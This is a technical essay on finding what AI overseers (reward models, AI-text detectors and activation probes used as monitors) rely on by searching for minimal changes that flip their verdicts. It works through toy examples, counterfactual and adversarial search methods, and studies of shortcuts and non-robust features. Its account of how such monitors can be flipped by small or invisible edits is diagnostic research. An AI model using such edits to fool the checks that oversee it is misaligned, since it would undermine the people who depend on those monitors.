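# Using changes that flip an overseer's verdict to find out what it relies on

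## What does it mean for an overseer to rely on a feature?

An overseer is a model whose verdict on an input, or on another model's behaviour, people use to decide what to reward, flag, accept or reject. For example, it might score a chatbot's answers during training, flag an essay as machine-written, or check a language model's internal state for signs of misuse. Its verdict may be a label, which depends on whether a score passes a threshold, or a preference between two responses.

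An overseer can reach the right verdict for bad reasons. A model meant to pick out correct answers may instead pick out well-formatted ones, and nobody will notice as long as the correct answers are also well formatted. One proposed way to find out what an overseer relies on is to search for the change that most easily flips its verdict and see what that change altered. To judge this method, we need a definition of "relying" on a feature that is strict enough that a test could fail to meet it.

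### Three overseers

A reward model learns from human preferences and then supplies the training signal for a language model. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. From many such choices the reward model learns to turn a prompt and a response into a single number, which, as Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, stands for how preferable the response is. Most reward models are language models with a small linear layer on top that produces the number. For a prompt x, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the usual training loss is

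loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ),

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss takes its name from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Only the difference between scores matters: adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. The formula is also silent on why the chosen response should win. Any feature that tends to separate chosen from rejected responses will lower the loss, whether or not the annotators cared about it.

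An AI-text detector gives a verdict on whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Schools, journals, employers and online platforms use such detectors, and the people judged usually cannot inspect or contest the verdicts. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between accuracy and ease of understanding. Detectors that count stylistic features, such as punctuation and parts of speech, are easy to understand but much less accurate. The strongest detectors are neural networks fine-tuned on human and machine text, but how they reach their verdicts is hard to understand. Other detectors need no such training and use the probability that a language model assigns to the text.

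A linear probe is much smaller and reads another network's activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes while producing an output. In the simplest version, the probe multiplies each token's activation vector h by a learned weight vector w, averages the results over the text, adds a constant b, and applies σ. If the result exceeds a threshold, the probe flags the text. The monitored network already computes these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their best probes, which are more elaborate than a linear one, detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since put probes of this kind into its Gemini models.

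Much of the evidence on what overseers rely on comes from image classifiers, which mostly aren't used as overseers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) draws most of its examples from vision because deep learning had some of its biggest successes there and the examples are easy to visualise. Images are also easier to change one feature at a time. An experimenter can cut an object out of a photograph and leave the rest alone, but it is hard to make an essay less formal without changing anything else about it. How far findings from images carry over to text and activations needs to be tested.

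### Reliance is an effect of intervention

An overseer relies on a feature if changing that feature alone, on inputs the overseer normally receives, changes its verdict. A feature here is either a property of the input, such as its length, or a direction in a network's activations that represents such a property.

For a reward model, reliance on an attribute can be measured as the average difference in score between responses and versions of them that differ only in that attribute. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures this causal effect, using a language model to write the altered versions. Changing one attribute alone is difficult, however. A rewrite meant to make a response more cheerful may also tidy its grammar, and part of the measured effect then comes from the grammar. The method includes a correction for this problem, which suggests that it can seriously distort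 the result.

The phrase "on inputs the overseer normally meets" matters just as much. An experimenter who can change the input freely can often push a model to a verdict by means that never occur in use. Such a result may reveal a serious weakness but give little evidence of how the model reaches its everyday verdicts.

An overseer's verdicts can correlate with a feature that the overseer doesn't rely on. Waterbirds, a standard test set for image classifiers, can illustrate this. Its images combine birds cut out of photographs with new backgrounds. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A perfect classifier that looks only at the bird would therefore give verdicts that match the background on 95% of the training images, even though swapping the background would never change its verdict. A classifier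 that looks only at the background would give the same verdicts on 95% of those images. Their verdicts on ordinary examples do little to distinguish the two classifiers, but moving a duck from water to a forest would change only the second one's verdict.

### Shortcuts and Clever Hans

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right verdict in the training data but is not what the overseer was meant to judge. The background in Waterbirds is one. In a simpler case, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned location. At least three rules fit the original pictures: shape, location,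 and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on similar pictures cannot show which rule the network learned, and nothing in the data marks shape as the intended one.

Researchers often call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping the answers with a hoof. A commission of experts apparently confirmed the performance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions to which they did not know the answer, and Hans failed. The horse had been reading slight, unintended cues from the questioner. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that Hans also failed when he could not see the questioner's face.

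The best-known machine counterpart also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. The study used a method that divides the classifier's score among the pixels of an image, producing a heatmap of which ones contributed most. For some horse pictures, those pixels were in a small copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse images had one. The pictures came from an automatic crawl of the photo site Flickr, where horse photographs very often had a watermark, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers nor the participants of the benchmark noticed for years.

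Editing the pictures confirmed what the heatmap had suggested, that the classifier relied on the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it classified the picture as "horse". These edits come close to the ideal intervention because a tag in the corner has nothing to do with the animal.

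The benchmark score did not reveal that the classifier relied on the tag. Its average precision on horses, which measures how well it ranks pictures of horses above other pictures, was 80.45%. A deep neural network scored nearly the same, 81.60%, but its heatmaps fell on the horse and rider, and removing the tag barely changed its verdict. The classifier cannot have relied on the tag alone, because four-fifths of the horse pictures had none. Grouping the heatmaps showed that it also responded to horses with riders, and to the hurdles and other surroundings of riding competitions. The neural network also used a shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes partly by the plain blue strips that software added at the borders to make the images square. An overseer can rely on several features at once, some of them legitimate, so finding one shortcut does not rule out others.

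### Features inside the network

When the feature is a direction in activations, changing it can also disturb other features, so the effect of one can be confused with the effect of another. This can happen because networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition), which makes features share directions and interfere. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models, though a well-supported one.

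Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual tool for separating the mixture. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training penalises both reconstruction errors and using too many directions. Many of the directions it finds respond to something a person can name.

Finding a feature in the activations does not show that the network uses it. Suppose a probe can predict, from the activations of an AI-text detector, whether an essay's author is a native speaker of English. The information is then decodable, but it may be left over from earlier processing, with nothing downstream reading it. To test for use, a researcher can remove it. If w is the probe's direction, the altered activation is

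h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

which deletes everything lying along w and keeps the rest. A change in the network's output afterwards is evidence that the deleted part mattered. Barez and colleagues set out two limits on this test. An unchanged output does not show that the network ignored the information, because a second copy may survive elsewhere. And the deletion may damage other features, so a changed output can mislead as well.

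Experiments of this type have had mixed results. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews cases in which the model used the features a probe had found, and others in which removing an easily decoded property, such as part of speech, did little harm. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions between what probes can decode and what affects the answer in image models trained to count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, yet swapping those parts between images changed the answer. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but swapping them no longer affected the answer.

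Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model that they had instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They ranked the model's SAE features by how closely each lined up with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's own choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common, though chance would give fewer than one. Deleting features that appeared on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%.

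The contrast shrank when they ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, to 12% for the shared features against 8.5% for the probe's own. This is also one probe on one model, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The more telling result is that deleting the probe-only features moved the probe's score far more than deleting the shared ones did. The probe relied on features that the language model mostly did not rely on. A probe always involves two networks, so a claim about reliance has to specify which one it concerns.

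### A toy overseer

A made-up example strips the problem down. Suppose two numbers describe every answer to a question, its polish and its correctness. Each runs from 0 to 2, and a value above 1 counts as polished, or as correct. An overseer is supposed to accept correct answers. It computes

score = 2 × polish − 2

and accepts whenever the score is above zero, which happens exactly when the answer is polished. Correctness does not appear in the formula. By the definition above, the overseer relies on polish and on nothing else.

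When polish and correctness agree in 95% of test answers, the toy overseer is 95% accurate, because its verdict is right whenever they agree and wrong whenever they differ. An overseer that judged correctness itself and got 5% of answers wrong would have the same score. On answers where polish is unrelated to correctness, that overseer could stay at 95%, while the toy overseer would drop to 50% if half the polished answers and half the unpolished ones were correct. Sorting the test answers by whether polish and correctness agree would expose the fault immediately, since the toy overseer gets every answer wrong where they differ. But only someone who already suspected that the overseer relied on polish would think of sorting them that way. A fresh test set from the same source as the training data does not help, because it will usually contain the same correlation.

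One possible way to find the features a model relies on is to make a minimal change to an input that flips the model's decision, then compare the two versions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026), a comparison of methods for repairing image classifiers, describes this method. The method works perfectly for the toy overseer because only polish can change its score. A real overseer takes in thousands of pixels or words, and the smallest change that flips its verdict may not be anything a person would recognise as a feature. Geirhos and colleagues note that alterations too small to see can make an image classifier fail completely. Like pasting in a copyright tag, such an alteration flips the verdict, but comparing the two images by eye would reveal nothing to repair.

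## How is a verdict-flipping change found, and when does it count as an explanation?

Searching for the smallest change that flips a verdict requires deciding what counts as small, and this choice can affect the result as much as the overseer does. Depending on the measure of size and the kind of input, the search can return a sentence that a loan applicant can act on or scattered pixel changes that nobody can see. Researchers disagree about whether these are different kinds of result or the same kind.

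### The objective

Call the original input x, the changed input x′ and the overseer's score f. The search looks for the x′ closest to x that gets the opposite verdict. That condition is awkward to handle directly, so most methods replace it with a penalty:

minimize d(x, x′) + λ · (f(x′) − s)²

Here d measures distance, s is a target score at or beyond the threshold, and λ sets the penalty for missing the target. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this formula in 2017 for explaining automated decisions. *EMAP* (Chapman-Rounds, Pazos and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure as alternating between minimizing the sum and raising λ. When λ is small, the solution barely changes the input, and as λ grows, the solution's score moves towards the target. A search can get stuck at a change that is smaller than similar changes but not the smallest overall, so Wachter,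 Mittelstadt and Russell recommended starting from several points. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) points out that solving the same problem can also produce adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so that a model misjudges them although the correct answer has stayed the same.

For a linear overseer the answer is a formula. Let f(x) = w·x + b, with the threshold at zero, and let d be ordinary straight-line distance. A change δ reaches the threshold when w·δ = −f(x). Any δ splits into a part along w and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles adds length and does nothing to the score, so the smallest change has none of it. That leaves δ = t·w for some number t, and substituting gives t‖w‖² = −f(x), so

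δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖².

This change lands exactly on the threshold, and the slightest further step flips the verdict. It alters each feature in proportion to its weight.

### The toy overseer, with two kinds of distance

The toy overseer from before has the score 2 × polish − 2. Writing correctness first and polish second, its weights are w = (0, 2). An answer at (0, 0), with no correctness and no polish, scores −2. The formula gives

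δ = 2 · (0, 2) / 4 = (0, 1).

The smallest change adds one point of polish and leaves correctness alone, which is the right diagnosis.

But in real answers polish and correctness tend to go together, and an answer that gains polish without gaining any correctness is a little unusual. A researcher who wants realistic edits might prefer a distance that takes this into account. The standard choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which makes a change cheap if it follows the way the data vary and expensive if it goes against it:

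d² = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Rescaling the features until they are uncorrelated and equally variable, applying the argument above, and scaling back gives

δ = −f(x) · Σw / (wᵀΣw).

Suppose polish and correctness each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5. Then Σ has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), so Σw = (1, 2), wᵀΣw = 4, and δ = (0.5, 1). The search now adds half a point of correctness, even though correctness has no effect on the score.

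| Change in (correctness, polish) | Score afterwards | Plain distance | Distance adjusted for the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| (0.5, 0) | −2 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The extra half point of correctness appears because answers with one more point of polish are, on average, half a point more correct. Someone comparing the two versions would see that both qualities had improved, and might reasonably conclude that the overseer rewards both. Applying the two parts of the edit separately tests this. Polish alone reaches the threshold, while correctness alone leaves the score at −2. The search for a realistic edit does not include this step, so the researcher has to add it.

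Plain distance has its own weakness because it depends on units. Suppose an overseer uses both features, with the score polish + correctness − 2. From (0, 0), the smallest change that flips the verdict is (1, 1). If we record correctness on a scale from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 2, the verdicts stay the same, but the smallest change becomes 1.98 points of polish and about 0.2 points of correctness, or 0.02 on the old scale, so correctness almost disappears from the diagnosis. Wachter and her co-authors suggested dividing each feature's change by how much that feature typically varies, which removes the dependence on units but leaves open how to treat correlations.

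### Weights and patterns

Neuroscientists had already encountered the difference between w and Σw. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, studied classifiers that infer a person's mental state from many channels, such as electrodes on the scalp. The classifier's weights specify how to combine the channels into a score. Its pattern describes how strongly each channel varies with that score, and for a single score it is proportional to Σw. So the smallest change is proportional to the weights under plain distance and to the pattern under the adjusted distance. The two changes are the same when the channels are uncorrelated and equally variable, but Haufe and colleagues note that channels in real brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated.

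The simplest example has two channels. The first records the signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second channel gets as much weight as the first, although it contains none of the signal.

In another of their examples, two classes differ only in channel 1, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and channel 2 alone has 0.04. The best linear combination reaches 0.92 and gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. The pattern is proportional to (1, 0).

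The pattern is the better guide for a surgeon deciding where to cut, who needs to know where the signal is. But it can mislead about what a classifier relies on. Moving channel 2 alone changes this classifier's score twice as fast as moving channel 1 alone, so the classifier relies heavily on channel 2, yet an edit along the pattern would leave channel 2 untouched. In the toy case, the pattern makes the opposite error by including a feature that the overseer does not use.

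Statisticians call a feature like channel 2 a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, however, so a good model uses age to adjust the reading, and this reliance on age is legitimate. An overseer might similarly use an essay's length to adjust a count of unusual words. Finding that an overseer relies on an apparently irrelevant feature therefore doesn't prove that the overseer is faulty.

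Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, take the opposite view of such findings. They call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the correct answer, and they fault any explanation method that assigns importance to a suppressor. For the best possible classifier on two correlated features, they calculate that the weights give the suppressor nonzero importance and the pattern gives it exactly zero. They also calculate that shuffling the suppressor's values among the examples raises the classifier's error, and they therefore count shuffling as another method that fails. By the definition of reliance used here, the shuffling result is correct, since the classifier does worse when that feature alone changes.

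The same distinction applies inside current networks. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) needed to find the direction in which a network's activations change when a concept, such as a watery background, is present. A probe trained to detect the concept may learn a different direction, because it can use other activations to cancel noise. They recommend subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it, provided that nothing else differs. For the Waterbirds images, they placed the same 64 birds on both land and water backgrounds. When they trained classifiers to stop relying on the background, this difference of averages worked better than the probes they tried. The difference of averages is therefore the direction to use for editing the background in the network, but finding out what a probe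 relies on requires looking at the probe's own weights.

### Ways of searching

Most overseers are not linear, so no formula gives the smallest change directly. But a smooth overseer behaves almost like a linear one near any given input, with its gradient in place of w. The gradient lists how fast the score changes as each number in the input changes. DeepFool, a standard method for finding adversarial examples, takes the closed-form step above, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats until the verdict flips. Such methods suit pixels and activations, which can change by tiny amounts, and they normally require access to the overseer's internals.

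A researcher who cannot use the overseer's gradients can train a substitute network to imitate the overseer and use the substitute's gradients instead. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues did this for a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees and has no useful gradient. Freiesleben warns that the result can serve as an explanation only if the substitute is very faithful to the overseer. A change found with the substitute may flip the real overseer's verdict and still not be the smallest change that does so. Other methods need only the overseer's verdicts. Evolutionary search, for instance, tries many variants and keeps the most promising ones.

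Researchers can instead search the latent space of a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a realistic image or record. They first find the z that reproduces the original input, then look for the smallest change to z that flips the verdict on the generator's output. This limits the search to what the generator can produce, which rules out much of the invisible noise.

This also brings back the correlation problem. Suppose the generator is linear, x = Az, and the entries of z are independent with equal variance. Then the data has covariance Σ = AAᵀ. The smallest step in z that flips the verdict is proportional to Aᵀw, which changes x in proportion to AAᵀw = Σw. In the toy case, this again changes correctness by half a point for every point of polish. Real generators are far from linear, but one trained on polished, correct answers also tends to change both together.

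Text is harder because it can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and there is no token halfway between "good" and "great". A search over tokens therefore tries substitutions, insertions and deletions and keeps those that change the score most. It may use gradients to choose which candidates to try first. Distance can be measured as the number of tokens changed, but this is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, since inserting one "not" can reverse a sentence.

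Finally, a researcher can ask a language model to rewrite the text, as in *RATE*. The rewrites usually read naturally, and the intended change is specified in advance. But only the instructions to the rewriter keep the edit small. This approach also tests only features that a person or model has proposed, whereas a gradient can reveal a feature that nobody had considered.

### One input or a whole dataset

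For a linear overseer, the best direction is w for every input, and only the length of the step varies. Other overseers can need different directions for different inputs. For example, an overseer might accept an answer when correctness × polish is above 1, with both still running from 0 to 2. The smallest change that flips the verdict adds only polish to an answer with full correctness and no polish, and only correctness to an answer with full polish and no correctness. Either result alone would reveal only one of the two features the overseer relies on.

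Chapman-Rounds and colleagues handle such variation by training one network to output a separate direction for each input. They argue that the smallest change that flips the verdict points towards the nearest decision boundary, so the features it changes most must have contributed most to the verdict. This holds near the input and depends on the units chosen for the features, but the same features may not matter elsewhere.

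A global direction is a single direction v that flips the verdict on most inputs in a dataset. The search for v doesn't minimize the change to any one x, and the step along v can be as long as each input needs. For images, searches inside diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, can find such directions. The nearest equivalent in text is a trigger word that flips the verdict wherever someone inserts it. A direction that works on thousands of inputs is less likely to reflect an oddity of one of them, though it may still reflect interference between features that a network stores close together. A global direction can also hide differences between inputs. For the overseer that multiplies, a direction that raises both features equally would flip most rejected answers without showing that some of them lacked only polish.

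### Explanation or adversarial example?

Wachter and her co-authors used the objective to produce explanations such as that the bank refused you a loan because your income was £30,000, and would have offered you one at £45,000. Since 2014, other researchers had been using much the same objective to alter images so that they looked unchanged to people but classifiers confidently got them wrong. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) calls this contrast the "explanatory divide" and asks why it exists if the mathematics is the same.

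Wachter and her co-authors suggested two reasons why adversarial examples fail as explanations. Work on adversarial examples used distance measures that spread small changes over many pixels, and the resulting images could not occur naturally. Browne and Swift reject both reasons. They cite experiments in which changing a single pixel was usually enough to move an image into at least one other class, yet such a change explains nothing. Altered images can also keep their effect after someone prints and photographs them, so they can exist in the world.

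For Browne and Swift, a change counts as an explanation when the dimensions it changes mean something to the person who receives it. Income is meaningful in this way because a loan applicant understands it and it bears on the loan, while the redness of a single pixel is not.

The toy overseer shows that this answer is partly right. Suppose an engineer sees each answer only as two unlabelled numbers, correctness + polish and correctness − polish. The flip (0, 1) now raises one number by 1 and lowers the other by 1. The overseer and the flip are the same as before, but the engineer learns very little without knowing what the numbers represent. Meaningful quantities therefore help people understand the result, but they don't make it true. The edit (0.5, 1) uses only meaningful quantities, yet its change in correctness wrongly suggests that the overseer relies on correctness.

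For networks that take in raw pixels or characters, Browne and Swift propose looking for meaning in the hidden layers. In their hypothetical example, a network labels an image "building" but would have labelled it "car" if a neuron that responds to hubcaps had been more active. In 2020 they doubted that such neurons were common, and pointed to a neuron that responded to cats, foxes and cars. Sparse autoencoders have since made many directions in activations interpretable, so the proposal is now more practical.

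Freiesleben proposes two formal criteria for telling counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples, the true label and closeness. He doesn't think meaning can define the difference, because researchers have built adversarial examples from meaningful data by altering features that experts consider irrelevant to the decision, and others have produced informative counterfactuals for images.

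An adversarial example must receive a wrong verdict, judged by the true label, while a counterfactual may receive a right or a wrong one. Freiesleben illustrates the difference with a hypothetical perfect classifier of handwritten digits. The smallest change that turns its "3" into a "9" produces an image that really shows a 9. This classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two cannot be the same.

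A toy overseer that judged correctness, with the score 2 × correctness − 2, would behave like the perfect classifier. Its smallest flip from (0, 0) adds one point of correctness, and past the threshold the answer really is correct. Adding polish to a wrong answer makes the overseer that judges polish accept it, even though the answer is still wrong. By Freiesleben's definitions, this flip is both a counterfactual and an adversarial example. That combination is the most useful for diagnosis, because if the correct verdict has not changed, the edit altered something other than what the overseer was supposed to judge.

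But the label does not identify the feature responsible. Suppose an answer has correctness 0.6 and no polish, and the realistic edit (0.5, 1) is applied with slightly more polish. Correctness rises to 1.1 and polish to just over 1. The answer is now correct and the overseer accepts it, so the change is not adversarial by Freiesleben's criterion, even though polish alone flipped the verdict, as before. For some inputs, there may be no true label. If a language model has smoothed out a student's essay, people can disagree about whether a person or a machine wrote it. Freiesleben acknowledges that experts may disagree about the correct answer for some inputs, and his definition of an adversarial example does not cover those.

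His other criterion is that a counterfactual must be the closest possible input with a different verdict, while an adversarial example need only lie within some chosen distance of the original. He requires this because a more distant input can include changes that weren't needed to flip the verdict. If the nearest successful loan application differs from the original only in income, a slightly more distant one might differ in income and gender, and the applicant could wrongly infer that gender made a difference.

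With plain distance, this rule works on the toy case. The misleading edit (0.5, 1) is longer than (0, 1), so the rule excludes it. With the distance adjusted for correlation, (0.5, 1) is shorter, so the rule excludes (0, 1) instead. The rule therefore keeps out irrelevant changes only if the chosen distance does not make them shorter than relevant ones. Freiesleben describes the choice of distance as an open problem in both fields.

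### How similar are the results in practice?

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the methods mathematically. For an overseer that is linear, at least locally, and a target score of zero, the formula of Wachter and her co-authors gives

δ = −f(x) · w / (‖w‖² + 1/λ),

with λ again the cost of missing the target. DeepFool gives −f(x) · w / ‖w‖². Both changes point along w and differ only in length. Pawelczyk and colleagues derive an upper limit on the distance between the two solutions, and a similar one for another standard adversarial method. The solutions are closer together when the original score is already near the target.

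In the toy case with λ = 1, the counterfactual method adds 0.8 points of polish, which isn't quite enough to flip the verdict, and DeepFool adds 1. With λ = 10, the gap shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.02. The paper also gives a finite λ at which the two methods should match exactly, but its derivation leaves out a factor, and at that λ the counterfactual method adds only 0.75 points in the toy case. With the factor restored, the two methods match only in the limit as λ goes to infinity. This correction doesn't change the paper's main conclusion.

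A counterfactual method and an adversarial method have identical objectives if they search with the same generator and can change every feature.

Pawelczyk and colleagues then ran the methods on data on loan applicants, criminal defendants and people's incomes. For each person, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them and measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. For a neural network predicting income, the gradient-based counterfactual method agreed with two gradient-based adversarial methods at 0.92 and 0.93, but with the generator-based adversarial method at only 0.74. The two generator-based methods, one for explanations and one for adversarial examples, agreed at 0.98. Agreement depended more on where the methods searched than on their intended purpose, as the toy calculation would also suggest.

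Pawelczyk and colleagues find this worrying and ask whether institutions that issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models. The toy overseer suggests a less alarming reading. Both kinds of method return "add a point of polish", which looks like a trick because the overseer judges the wrong thing, but it accurately describes how the overseer decides.

### Making image changes meaningful

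Invisible changes to images remain a problem for diagnosis. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, trace them partly to the depth of the networks. Each layer can amplify a change in certain directions, so a carefully chosen speck at the input can grow enormously by the output. Their remedy is to add a third term to the objective:

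(margin − T)² + λ′ · (change in middle layers)² + λ · (change in image)²

The margin is the current label's score minus that of its closest rival. The target T is below zero, so reaching it changes the label. The middle term, which is new, penalizes a change that greatly alters the network's intermediate responses, which is how the invisible specks flip the label.

The resulting changes are still too faint to see, but a map of where they fall tends to highlight an object rather than the background. Penalizing more layers makes the highlighted region more compact. Elliott and colleagues tested this on 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, by drawing a box around the main highlighted region and checking whether it overlapped enough with the object's true location. The method failed on 46% of images without the new term, 43% with it, and 41% when they also multiplied the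 map by the gradient. The best of the other explanation methods they tried failed on 44%, so the improvement is modest.

How the constraint would treat the toy overseer depends on what the middle layer contains. If the layer holds polish and correctness as two separate numbers, the smallest change is still (0, 1). But an overseer that gives the same verdict in every case could instead hold polish − correctness and correctness in that layer, then add them to recover polish. Adding one point of polish changes the first number by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the squared changes sum to 1. Adding half a point of correctness as well changes each number by 0.5, so the sum falls to 0.5. If the middle-layer term dominates, the search therefore returns (0.5, 1), the same misleading edit as before.

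The localization test can also penalize a correct diagnosis, because it counts a change as correct only when it falls on the object. For the horse classifier that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined, a faithful method should often have highlighted the copyright tag in the corner, and the test would have counted each of those results as an error.

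## Do flipping directions show features the model uses, or accidents of how it stores them?

The toy overseer's flips could change only polish or correctness, so we could always name what had changed. For an image classifier, the smallest change that flips the verdict is often a faint speckle over the whole picture. The speckle may contain a pattern that people cannot see but that does predict the right answer. Or it may flip the verdict because superposition makes features overlap inside the network. In that case, the speckle may play no part in the classifier's ordinary verdicts.

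### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether the speckle predicts anything. Their main experiment had five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on a set of photographs.
2. For each training photograph, pick a target class, normally a wrong one, and search for a tiny change that makes the classifier choose it. A dog might now get the verdict "cat", though a person still sees a dog.
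3. Relabel the changed photograph with the target class.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on the relabelled photographs alone.
5. Test the new classifier on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. If the speckle meant nothing, the new classifier would have no way to learn what real cats look like. But it did learn:

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
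|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed photographs, target class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten equally common classes, so guessing would score 10%. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

The last row is the strongest evidence. Its labels were changed by a fixed rule, under which every dog might be labeled a cat and every cat a bird. A classifier could learn these labels from what dogs and cats look like, but it would then call real dogs cats and score close to zero on ordinary photographs. The new classifier got 43.7% of them right, so it must have learned something from the speckle that also goes with the right class in unaltered photographs.

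Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns useful, non-robust features. With labels y = ±1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning f(x) tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when each input is given the small change that lowers y·f(x) the most. Ordinary training favors useful features regardless of whether they are robust.

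It may seem odd that the most useful feature can also be the easiest to reverse, but a small example shows how. Suppose a classifier sees two measurements, A and B, which vary independently. In one class A averages 1 and in the other −1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. B averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Used alone, A gives the right answer 84% of the time and B 98%, because B's averages are twice as far from the midpoint relative to its spread. The best linear classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance:

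score = A + 40B.

A typical member of the first class, at (1, 0.1), scores 5. The smallest change that brings the score to zero lowers B by 0.125 and A by only 0.003. A person who notices only changes above 0.5 would not see this change, but it correctly indicates that the classifier relies mainly on B. Replacing B with its typical value from the other class lowers the score to −3 and flips the verdict, while doing the same to A lowers the score only to 3.

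In a similar model with two Gaussian classes, Ilyas and colleagues prove that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the ordinary distance used to limit the change and a distance based on the data's covariance. Their explanation also predicts that changes that flip one network should flip others, since networks that learn from similar data will find similar non-robust features. They trained five network designs on the relabelled photographs, and the changes that flipped the original classifier worked most often on the designs that learned the most from those photographs.

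### Some flips teach nothing

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published by the online journal *Distill* in August 2019, Goh (2019) asked whether the tiny changes had added faint traces of visible features. Goh trained a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 photographs, using only ten features that small changes provably cannot reverse. The classifier scored 23.5% with random target classes, so part of the 63.3% in the table may come from visible features. It scored 6.8% with the fixed rule, which is below chance, so Goh found no sign that visible features explain the 43.7%.

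Eric Wallace's reply, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, described the result as distillation, in which a new network learns an old one's behaviour from its labels. The original team largely agreed in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They argued that the new network must be learning features, because it can have a different design and so cannot be copying weights. They gave the example of a mediocre classifier that associates green backgrounds with frogs and labels a horse in a field "frog". A network trained on such labels will also associate green with frogs, and will classify some real frogs correctly.

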